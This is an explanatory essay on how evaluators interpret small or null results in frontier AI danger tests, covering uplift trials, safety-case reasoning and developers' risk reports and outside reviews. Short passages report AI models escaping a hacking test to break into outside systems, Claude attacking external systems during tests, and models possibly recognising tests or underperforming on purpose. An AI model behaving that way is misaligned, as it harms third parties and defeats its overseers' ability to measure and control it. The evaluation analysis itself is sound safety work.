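Whether the trial rules out a worrying effect depends partly on how one measures the effect. In percentage points, the interval for the core tasks runs from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better. That excludes the 15-point improvement the forecasters expected and the 21.6 points the researchers had planned for. The result would also pass an equivalence test with a limit of 10 points. But it would fail a test with a limit of double the success rate, because going from 6.6 to 13.2 percent is an increase of only 6.6 points, which is within the interval.

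The difference in percentage points depends heavily on how hard the trial was. If almost nobody can finish the tasks in eight weeks, even a useful model may add only a few points. The ratio of the two groups' success rates probably carries over better to people with more time, but the trial measured it imprecisely. If the models made no difference, a trial with this success rate would need about 730 participants to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a doubling, nearly five times as many as Active Site had.

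Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model to get more from their data. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 percent probability that access helps at least a little. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, even though the raw success rate was lower with AI models than without.

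These estimates use more information than the nine successes alone, as combining the heart attack trials did. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and five tasks give limited evidence about a typical one. The result supports "probably some help, and probably not a large amount" better than "no uplift".

The participants' partial progress points the same way. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with models than without reached the step. The 22 comparisons are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so this pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. The model group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Its success rate on that task was also higher, and the difference was not quite significant among all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among those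 who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025).

The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks because they reasoned that each task measures a separate skill. This makes a false alarm more likely and a missed effect less likely than under OpenAI's approach.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says in its summary that the intervals are wide and that the data give "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is a fair reading for average novices using mid-2025 models. A reader who sees only the figures of 5 and 7 percent could easily conclude that the models were useless.

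### When nobody reaches the goal

Developers also run such trials. In Anthropic's virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, laboratory protocols written with the model's help contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol.

No one produced a complete protocol, which is a null result, but the fall in errors suggests that the newer model was more helpful. As a rough illustration, if critical failures occurred independently of each other, the chance of a protocol having none would be about 0.14 percent with Opus 4.6 and 1.4 percent with Mythos Preview. Even with this tenfold increase, a study would need about 220 protocols written with Mythos Preview to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one without a critical failure. Errors probably cluster in the work of less skilled people, so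 protocols without critical failures may be more common than this calculation suggests.

Counting errors therefore makes a small trial much more sensitive than counting complete successes. Walsh points out that OpenAI's scoring in 2024 lost some of this advantage because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 measures progress from one model to the next, but not how much either model adds to an internet search.

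Trials done entirely on a computer can find clear effects. A study by Scale Labs, SecureBio and university researchers found that novices with language models consistently outperformed novices with only internet search on complex biosecurity tasks. The novices with models also outperformed trained experts on several benchmarks. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them, so the novices probably didn't use the models to their full potential.

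The contrast with Active Site's trial suggests that success on written tasks does not carry over fully to laboratory work. Hong and colleagues think novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In their trial, models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn some laboratory skills more easily by watching.

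### From participants to attackers

Volunteers in a trial may have less time and determination than attackers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, made this objection to OpenAI's study, in which people worked alone for at most five hours. A real group could work together for much longer and learn from its mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged both limits but replied that individuals have carried out biological attacks before and only two of its 100 participants ran out of time. RAND's teams had much more time and still showed no benefit, though they used weaker models that often refused to help.

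Participants may also get less help from a model than it could give. In Active Site's trial, 40 percent of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models spot mistakes. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote for METR that trials like this measure a model's ability together with people's skill in using it. Such trials may therefore understate what people will achieve once they have more practice and better tools.

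Other parts of the design made the work easier than a real attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, divided the work into separate tasks, and used a virus that is generally easier to make than influenza. Finishing all three tasks would not show that someone could set up a laboratory and make a dangerous virus, so the 5 and 7 percent figures are not estimates of how often real attackers would succeed.

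Trials also take so long that newer models surpass the ones being tested. RAND used models from the summer of 2023 and published in January 2024. Active Site began its trial in June 2025 and published in February 2026, and Righetti counted four frontier models released during that trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools make fewer errors in analysing DNA.

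The result for the internet-only group should stay useful for longer, because it doesn't depend on which model is newest. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how much novices could do without AI. Later studies can use the rate measured in this group to decide how many participants they need.

Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. A company may then release a model before a trial finds a problem, which he considers tolerable only if misuse in the meantime is unlikely and the company can still tighten its safeguards. These conditions rule out models whose weights anyone can download. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, but Righetti thinks finding people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money.

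A trial testing whether models help experts design new weapons would be even harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and researchers have no established protocol to grade a new design against.

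## What have developers concluded when tests found nothing, and has it held up?

Tests and trials often end without settling whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but the developer still has to choose safeguards. The choice then depends on a default rule, which can be lenient (the model counts as below the threshold until someone shows that it is above) or cautious (it counts as above until someone rules that out).

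### Two defaults and one ambiguous result

Suppose the evaluator in the invented test accepts a 5 percent risk of error under either default. Ruling out a 5 percent success rate takes 59 attempts without a success, so after 20 such attempts the evaluator would still treat the model as dangerous under the cautious default. Showing that the rate is above 5 percent takes at least four successes in 20 attempts, so under the lenient default the evaluator would treat the same model as harmless, even if it had succeeded three times.

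Small tests cause different mistakes under the two defaults. Under the lenient default, a model that succeeds in 15 percent of attempts, three times the danger level, would pass the invented test about 65 percent of the time. Under the cautious default, even a model that never succeeds would fail the test. A developer who hopes to avoid extra safeguards therefore does best with a small test under the lenient default and a large one under the cautious default.

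Which default is better depends on how bad each mistake is. Of 1,000 models like the invented one, 872 fail all 20 attempts, and 72 of those are dangerous. Extra safeguards on all 872 would restrict about 11 harmless models for every dangerous one. The safeguards are worthwhile if they work and if releasing a dangerous model without them is more than 11 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. Most people would probably accept that ratio for a weapon that could start a pandemic, but not for every lesser harm.

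### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 protections as a cautious default, rather than the basic level, ASL-2. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company was "no longer comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3 safeguards" for Opus 4, but did rule out that need for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.

One piece of evidence was a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans:

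| Help available | Average score | Compared with internet only | Score range within the stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 times | 31% to 53% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 times | 50% to 76% |
| Level that called for ASL-3 | 70% | 2.8 times | |

Opus 4 scored below the ASL-3 level of 70 percent, so a lenient default would have cleared it on this trial alone. But 70 percent was within the margin of error for Opus 4, though well outside the one for Sonnet 4, so the trial could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Both margins would be wider if they included the uncertainty in the internet-only score. Anthropic also had evidence from biosecurity specialists at Deloitte, who judged that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, although it still made errors that would stop many attackers.

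The ASL-3 safeguards include filters that check conversations as they happen, rewards for outsiders who find ways past them, and protection against theft of the model's weights. Sonnet 4 kept the basic protections, mainly usage rules and training to refuse harmful requests.

It is still unclear whether Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had "significant uncertainty about the level of risk actually posed by Opus 4" and its successors. It didn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about how much hands-on experience matters, and the tests could only use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

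The decision also made an answer less likely. Anthropic has since required ASL-3 safeguards for every model with similar or greater general abilities, and it reserves the expensive planning trial for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. The February report therefore gives the Opus 4 result instead of one for Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, but the company learns less about its most capable models.

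### GPT-6 Astra

A much clearer answer followed OpenAI's use of the cautious default. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target after being told only the goal.

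OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert opinion. It called the evaluations preliminary but acted on them immediately. The company moved work with Astra into isolated environments with restricted network access, strengthened protection of the weights, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training and tests.

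Further testing soon supported the decision. In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical after the model built working attacks on a browser and an operating system. Under a lenient default, the company could have kept using the model under its old controls while waiting for that evidence. Weeks before the announcement, other OpenAI models had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, so an internal test could plausibly cause harm.

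One success does not show that the cautious default is usually right, and this case was not a typical null result because OpenAI's first results for Astra were already strong.

### The case against the cautious default

Safeguards have drawbacks even when they work. Biology filters also block legitimate scientists, and Anthropic manually vets the users it exempts from them. OpenAI's pause delayed work on its own model, and some of that work may have been useful for defence. If a developer applies the strictest safeguards to every model whose danger it can't rule out, most of the people who lose access will be users of harmless models, as in the invented test.

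Another objection is that "cannot rule out" becomes less informative the more often developers use it. With 20 attempts per model, the cautious default gives all 1,000 invented models this verdict, so someone who hears it should still put the chance of danger at 20 percent. More attempts make the verdict more informative. If each model gets 59 attempts and harmless models succeed 1 percent of the time, "cannot rule out" raises the chance of danger to about 35 percent, and "ruled out" lowers it to about 2 percent.

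OpenAI's announcement was informative because the company had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High threshold. By contrast, Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards to models stronger than Opus 4 whatever a new trial might show, so the public learns which safeguards the company uses but little about how dangerous each model is.

Developers can also choose a different default for each threshold. Anthropic treats its models as able to help with known biological weapons because it can't rule this out. Its February report shows that it reached the opposite conclusion about AI research, where the evidence was also ambiguous.

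These objections are mainly reasons to run tests large enough to clear a harmless model, and to publish the probability of danger separately from the decision about safeguards. They don't make the lenient default better for severe harms.

### From thresholds to overall ratings

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety policy that relies less on ruling thresholds in or out. Instead, its periodic risk reports give each kind of catastrophic risk an overall rating in words. The first report gave these ratings:

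| Risk | Rating in February 2026 | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | "Very low but not negligible" | no sign of dangerous goals, limited abilities, internal monitoring |
| Automated research | "Very low" | models can't yet do the work |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | safeguards |
| New chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | models don't yet give enough help |

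The report partly explains the change. A capability threshold concerns only the model, but the risk also depends on the safeguards around it. In its recommendations on sabotage, Anthropic says that a developer's case can at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". This is an inability argument, which holds that the risk is acceptable because the model cannot cause the harm. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer must add other evidence, such as monitoring, restrictions on the model's access and signs that it does not tend to deceive.

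The new policy also has fewer firm consequences. In an exchange described in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had given up its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Both points have merit. When models already score near the maximum on a test, the developer needs some way to use other evidence. But a developer that has committed to stop unless it can rule out a danger must stop when the evidence is weak, while an overall judgement lets it decide how much weak evidence should count.

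The rating for automated research already involved a lot of judgement. Anthropic based it entirely on the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 lacked the capability. The model scored at or near the maximum on most of one set of internal research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out that it matched an entry-level researcher only if it had scored below 0.6. It solved about 21 of 45 hard programming problems.

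The threshold concerned the work of large, top-tier research teams, so failing to rule out that the model could match an entry-level researcher did not mean it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was still far from automating all its research, but acknowledged that this was getting harder to show with concrete tests.

It also relied on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether, with better tools, the model had a more than 50 percent chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the report, none thought so. Because the sample is small, the upper bound on the share of staff who would say yes is still about 17 percent, even if the 16 were selected at random. The answers also don't distinguish someone who thought the chance was 40 percent from someone who thought it was zero, because both would have said no.

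METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report in May and concluded that it did not adequately support the rating. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. The correction matters little statistically, raising the upper bound only from 17 to 18 percent, but the report had very little other evidence that pointed clearly towards inability.

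METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument focused on whether AI could fully automate research, when AI could speed up research a great deal before then. This objection soon became more important.

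### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic's revised policy, in force since July 2026, sets a numerical threshold for that kind of acceleration. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI automation, rather than something like additional computing power, explains the speed-up.

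In February, Anthropic's best estimate, held with low confidence, was that progress had been "relatively steady over the last year or so". But by August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main software. In its risk report that month, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

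*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

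METR had the better argument about wording. A central estimate just below 2 leaves a substantial chance that the true value is above 2, unless the likely error is strongly one-sided. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold.

Anthropic again reported in its September system cards that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the reported speed-up was 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a card for one of the smaller Haiku models.

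On November 5, the outside evaluator, METR, published its own measurement in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

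Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the public part of the evidence. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many benchmarks into one index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Anthropic has not crossed the threshold under the lenient default, because the lower end of the interval is below 2, but it has crossed it under the cautious default, because the upper end is above 2.

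The estimate also depends on which models are included. METR got 1.9 by including recent models that Anthropic used only internally. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and that its pace did not otherwise change. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its own figures suggested, or that developers differ in how closely they tune their models to benchmarks.

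AI's share of the speed-up is harder still to estimate. METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 comes from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic's finding of no doubling "due to AI" could therefore be correct even if overall progress had doubled. The policy's threshold is easier to meet, because it requires only that AI plausibly explains the doubling.

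METR applied this threshold to the models Anthropic had on July 15, the date the August risk report covers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The two conclusions are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be reached before the danger is high.

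Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also says much of the removed evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing everything might not have ended the disagreement.

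Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, went further and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On her assumptions, doubling overall progress would require researchers to work roughly four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times as fast once the easiest ideas are gone. Doubling their speed would not be enough because progress also depends on computing power, both directly and for testing new ideas.

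Cotra's reasoning lends some support to Anthropic's conclusion in February. Staff surveyed then typically thought AI had doubled their productivity, which in her simple model would speed up overall progress by only about 20 to 30 percent. That estimate depends on people judging their own productivity correctly, which METR doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to explain a later productivity survey, including the exact question and how long people spent answering.

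Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then declared the threshold met in an amended filing on November 10. It based this declaration on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Anthropic thus accepted the warning but did not accept that the threshold had already been crossed in July. This is consistent with its policy, which counts expected as well as observed acceleration. That rule makes sense because it takes months of data to establish a rate of progress, so a developer that waited for a clear doubling would always learn of it late.

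The same rule makes the earlier null results less reassuring. The company must say whether it expects a doubling as well as whether it has observed one, and a finding that none has been observed covers only the second. In August, its central estimate was just below 2 and its models were still improving, so a forecast would have been more useful to readers than "not yet". The declaration came less than three months later.

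Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, also reports a null result, "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and adds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. The qualification "end-to-end" matters because AI can greatly speed up several stages of a project without speeding up the whole if people still have to do the slowest stage. The overall pace may then rise quickly once AI takes over that stage too.

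Future null results on automated research will probably be weaker evidence. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low in August, but with less confidence because models had saturated its best tests. METR has the same problem with public models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

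### Ratings that Anthropic later revised

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" to "low". It also raised two other ratings, neither above "low", including the one for known chemical and biological weapons. Its February verdict on those weapons had relied on safeguards that included bioweapon filters. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company later found the filters had not covered 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors over 11 months. Anthropic then revised both its February verdict and its current one.

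No capability test could have found this mistake. Anthropic had already assumed that its models might be dangerous, so the low rating depended on the filters being on. When a developer relies on safeguards because it can't rule out a capability, it has to check both how often they stop harmful requests and whether they are running everywhere people use the model.

The other change was to the risk rating for harm a model might cause on its own. In an October practice risk report for Anthropic, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk of harmful autonomous actions "very low, but not fully negligible". The February report used nearly the same words for sabotage. In August, after incidents in which Claude attacked outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low".

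People disagreed about what the incidents showed. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic attributed them to a "misconfiguration" rather than to misaligned goals, but it later retreated from the letter. A wrongly configured test explains how a model could reach real systems, but it doesn't fully explain why the model attacked them. This matters because a low rating for sabotage depends partly on how models behave when a restriction fails.

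The argument behind the new rating consists largely of verbal probabilities. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, one central claim is that severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four arguments support it:

| Source of evidence | Judgement about hidden misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | "unlikely" |
| Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment | "somewhat unlikely" |
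| The training that these particular models received | "somewhat unlikely" |
| Tests of the models' behaviour | "unlikely" |

Like several clean tests, these arguments together strongly support the conclusion only if they don't share a blind spot. Anthropic lists a possible one, which is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This could make the behavioural tests misleading, and also the company's experience of earlier models, which came partly from similar tests. Readers can't calculate from words like "unlikely" how much this weakens the conclusion.

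*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of this part of the report. According to Mowshowitz, the reviewers questioned the section's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Their agreement is weaker support than METR's later work on research acceleration, because they used only the internal version of the risk report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions when Anthropic checked it.

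In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had published the August report, though some of its contents alarmed him. The company disclosed mistakes it could have kept private, including some that made its earlier ratings look too low. If a developer never revises a rating, it may have judged every risk correctly, or it may have stopped looking for mistakes.

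## How can an evaluator arrive at a stated probability of danger?

Readers can't tell from a rating of "low" or "very low" whether the developer means a chance of 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000. An evaluator who wants to give a number has to start with the reasoning that connects the test results to the harm, because a mistake anywhere in that reasoning makes the number wrong.

### The steps in an inability argument

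In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) write out this reasoning for hacking. Their main claim is that releasing a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, because the system is not capable enough. They break this into claims narrow enough for a test result to support each one. They also list defeaters, the safety engineers' term for doubts that could undermine a step.

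| Step | Example of a claim | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The easiest harms to cause include helping a non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure | Governments may keep relevant attacks secret |
| Proxy tasks | A system that fails a set of hacking puzzles can't give this help | Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the system does badly on |
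| Test settings | The tests cover the ways in which people would use the system | Attackers may have better tools that they keep to themselves |
| Results | The system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice, even at its best | Attackers may have better data for further training |

The template focuses on the easiest harms because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning assumes that tasks hard for people are also hard for AI systems, which is not always true.

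Evaluators cannot test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. The template instead relies on the developer to notice such attacks after release and take the system offline. Goemans and colleagues caution that the harm may happen before the developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* notes that people already make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. The institute adds that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the danger threshold. A small error in the test or the threshold then matters much more.

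Some safety engineers think this kind of argument starts too late. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases treat a system as safe because the developer found no problems at release. They compare this with aviation, where a system is safe to use because of the decisions engineers made throughout development, and not just because it didn't crash in tests.

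A good test may be enough to support the narrow claim that a model lacks one ability. But evidence from the model's development can help because its weaknesses differ from those of a test. For instance, if a developer kept dangerous biology out of the training data, that is a reason to expect the model to be unable to help with it, even if the tests are poor.

### When the test might not work

In the template, each claim is either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that giving each one a probability might be more accurate. Using probabilities makes a large difference in the invented test.

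Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the test would show nothing even if the model were dangerous, perhaps because the tasks are unsuitable or the model is holding back. A dangerous model then fails all n attempts with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95^n

| Clean attempts | Credence if the test certainly works | Credence with the 10% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 8.2% | 9.6% |
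| 59 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 0.15% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | below 0.001% | 2.4% |

Suppose that of 1,000 models like this one, 200 are dangerous, and the test can't detect 20 of those. Enough attempts would eventually expose the other 180, leaving 820 models with a clean record, of which 20, or 2.4 percent, are dangerous. After 100 clean attempts, about 95 percent of the remaining dangerous models are ones the test can't detect, so another 100 attempts would be almost useless.

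A long run of identical results can make a conclusion less certain. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of police identity parades. Suppose a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time, but in 1 percent of parades a biased set-up leads witnesses to pick the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. If the chance of guilt starts at 50 percent, it peaks at about 94 percent when three witnesses all pick the suspect and falls to about 59 percent when ten do, because ten witnesses rarely all agree unless the parade is biased.

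The same can happen in a capability test if harmless models occasionally succeed. Suppose they succeed in 1 percent of attempts, and there is a 10 percent chance that the test is broken for every model, for example because the grader marks every answer as a failure. After 100 clean attempts, the credence that the model is dangerous is 5.8 percent, but after 500 it is back up to 19 percent. A working test would almost certainly have recorded a success by then, so the clean record is mainly evidence that the test is broken. The score of zero on OpenAI's protein question was a warning that the test might be broken, because guessing would have scored higher.

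Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for doubt about an argument. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument against it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report usually gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is right. In the paper's example, a report puts this probability at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

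The formula gives the same answer for the invented test. After 100 clean attempts, the chance that the test doesn't work has risen from 10 to 12.2 percent, because a test that doesn't work always gives a clean result. The credence in danger is still 20 percent if the test doesn't work and 0.15 percent if it does, so the weighted average is 2.6 percent.

Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a risk estimate. When the estimate is already close to zero, it has little room to fall, so doubt almost always raises it.

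Some doubt is reasonable even about careful work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Journals retract papers only for serious flaws that other researchers notice, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Tests of AI capabilities are newer than most biomedical methods, so a 10 percent doubt doesn't seem excessive.

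### What the cost of errors requires

By Kaur's rule for weighing errors, a developer that considers a wrongful release L times as bad as a needless delay needs a credence of at most 1 / (L + 1) before releasing the model. For the invented test, this gives:

| Wrongful release is worse than delay by a factor of | Highest acceptable credence | Clean attempts needed if the test certainly works | With the 10% doubt |
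|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 18 | 22 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 32 | 43 |
| 30 | 3.2% | 40 | 65 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 63 | no number is enough |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 108 | no number is enough |

At 100 to 1, the credence must be no more than about 1 percent, and the doubtful test can never bring it that low. The evaluator can work this out before testing and spend the budget on something else.

One way to meet the 1 percent standard is to reduce the chance that the test doesn't work to below 4 percent. If that chance were 2 percent, 76 clean attempts would be enough. But it is hard to show that the chance is so small. Repeated runs on one positive control show only that the test works on that model. To show with 95 percent confidence that the test misses fewer than 4 percent of dangerous models, an evaluator would need to run it on about 74 different dangerous models and detect every one.

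A second kind of test is more practical. Suppose it also has a 10 percent chance of not working, for reasons unrelated to the first test's. Two hundred clean attempts on the first test leave the credence at 2.4 percent, but 100 on each test would lower it to 0.28 percent. Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments for this reason. But if half the doubt about each test comes from a shared problem, such as deliberate underperformance, the credence can't fall below 1.3 percent.

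The developer can also reduce the harm that being wrong would cause. If safeguards would prevent 90 percent of the harm from a dangerous model, the ratio of 100 to 1 becomes 10 to 1, and 22 clean attempts are enough. This works only if the safeguards are as good as the developer thinks.

No test can determine the ratio, because it depends on how people weigh the harm against the delay. Developers also have a reason to choose a lower ratio than the public would, because they bear much of the loss from a delay, while most of the harm from a dangerous release would fall on other people.

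### Putting a number on a whole argument

Unlike the invented test, a real argument involves many doubts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate confidence in part of the template's hacking argument. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The evaluator first builds an argument in which each conclusion follows logically from the claims below it. The evaluator then looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and either answers them or changes the argument. Finally, the evaluator decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable, and calculates a confidence figure only if the argument passes all these checks.

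Barrett and colleagues worked through the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. They chose these values for illustration:

| Part of the argument | Confidence based on the evidence | Confidence that the evidence applies |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
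| The system goes offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| There are no delays between these steps | 0.8 | (none) |

If the seven values are independent, multiplying them gives a confidence of 0.17 in the whole claim. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead. They come to 1.5, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero.

To reach 95 percent confidence in the claim, each of the seven values would have to be about 99.3 percent. In an argument with 50 parts, each would have to be 99.9 percent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures, because many parts require guesses about the future. For example, someone has to estimate how likely executives would be to shut down a profitable product within a day.

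The calculation has other problems. The same staff and budget may be responsible for both monitoring and shutdown, in which case the parts are not independent. Every added claim also lowers the result, so a thorough argument can score worse than a careless one. The evaluator can correct for this by hand, but that adds another subjective judgement.

Barrett and colleagues conclude, as Bloomfield and Rushby had, that the method is better for comparing arguments than for determining how much confidence an argument deserves. In the example, resolving the main doubt about monitoring raises the result from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving the one about the shutdown raises it only to 0.20, so the developer should probably work on monitoring first.

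Low confidence in a safety argument also doesn't mean that danger is likely, because the model may still be safe if the argument fails. The evaluator is then left with their starting credence in danger. Suppose an evaluator is 95 percent confident in an argument that rules out danger, and would put the chance of danger at 20 percent without it. The overall probability of danger is 5 percent of 20 percent, or 1 percent. Seven independent parts at 99.3 percent each give about 95 percent confidence in the whole argument, so on these assumptions they would just about meet the 100-to-1 standard.

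### Where the starting credence comes from

Every figure for the invented test depends on the 20 percent that the evaluator started with. Other starting points, with the same 10 percent doubt about the test, give very different results:

| Credence before the test | After 20 clean attempts | After 100 | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2% | 0.55% | 0.52% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
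| 20% | 9.6% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 30% | 9.5% | 9.1% |

An evaluator who starts with a 5 percent probability of danger can meet the 1 percent standard after 45 attempts that find no danger, but one who starts at 10 percent can't meet it with any number of such attempts.

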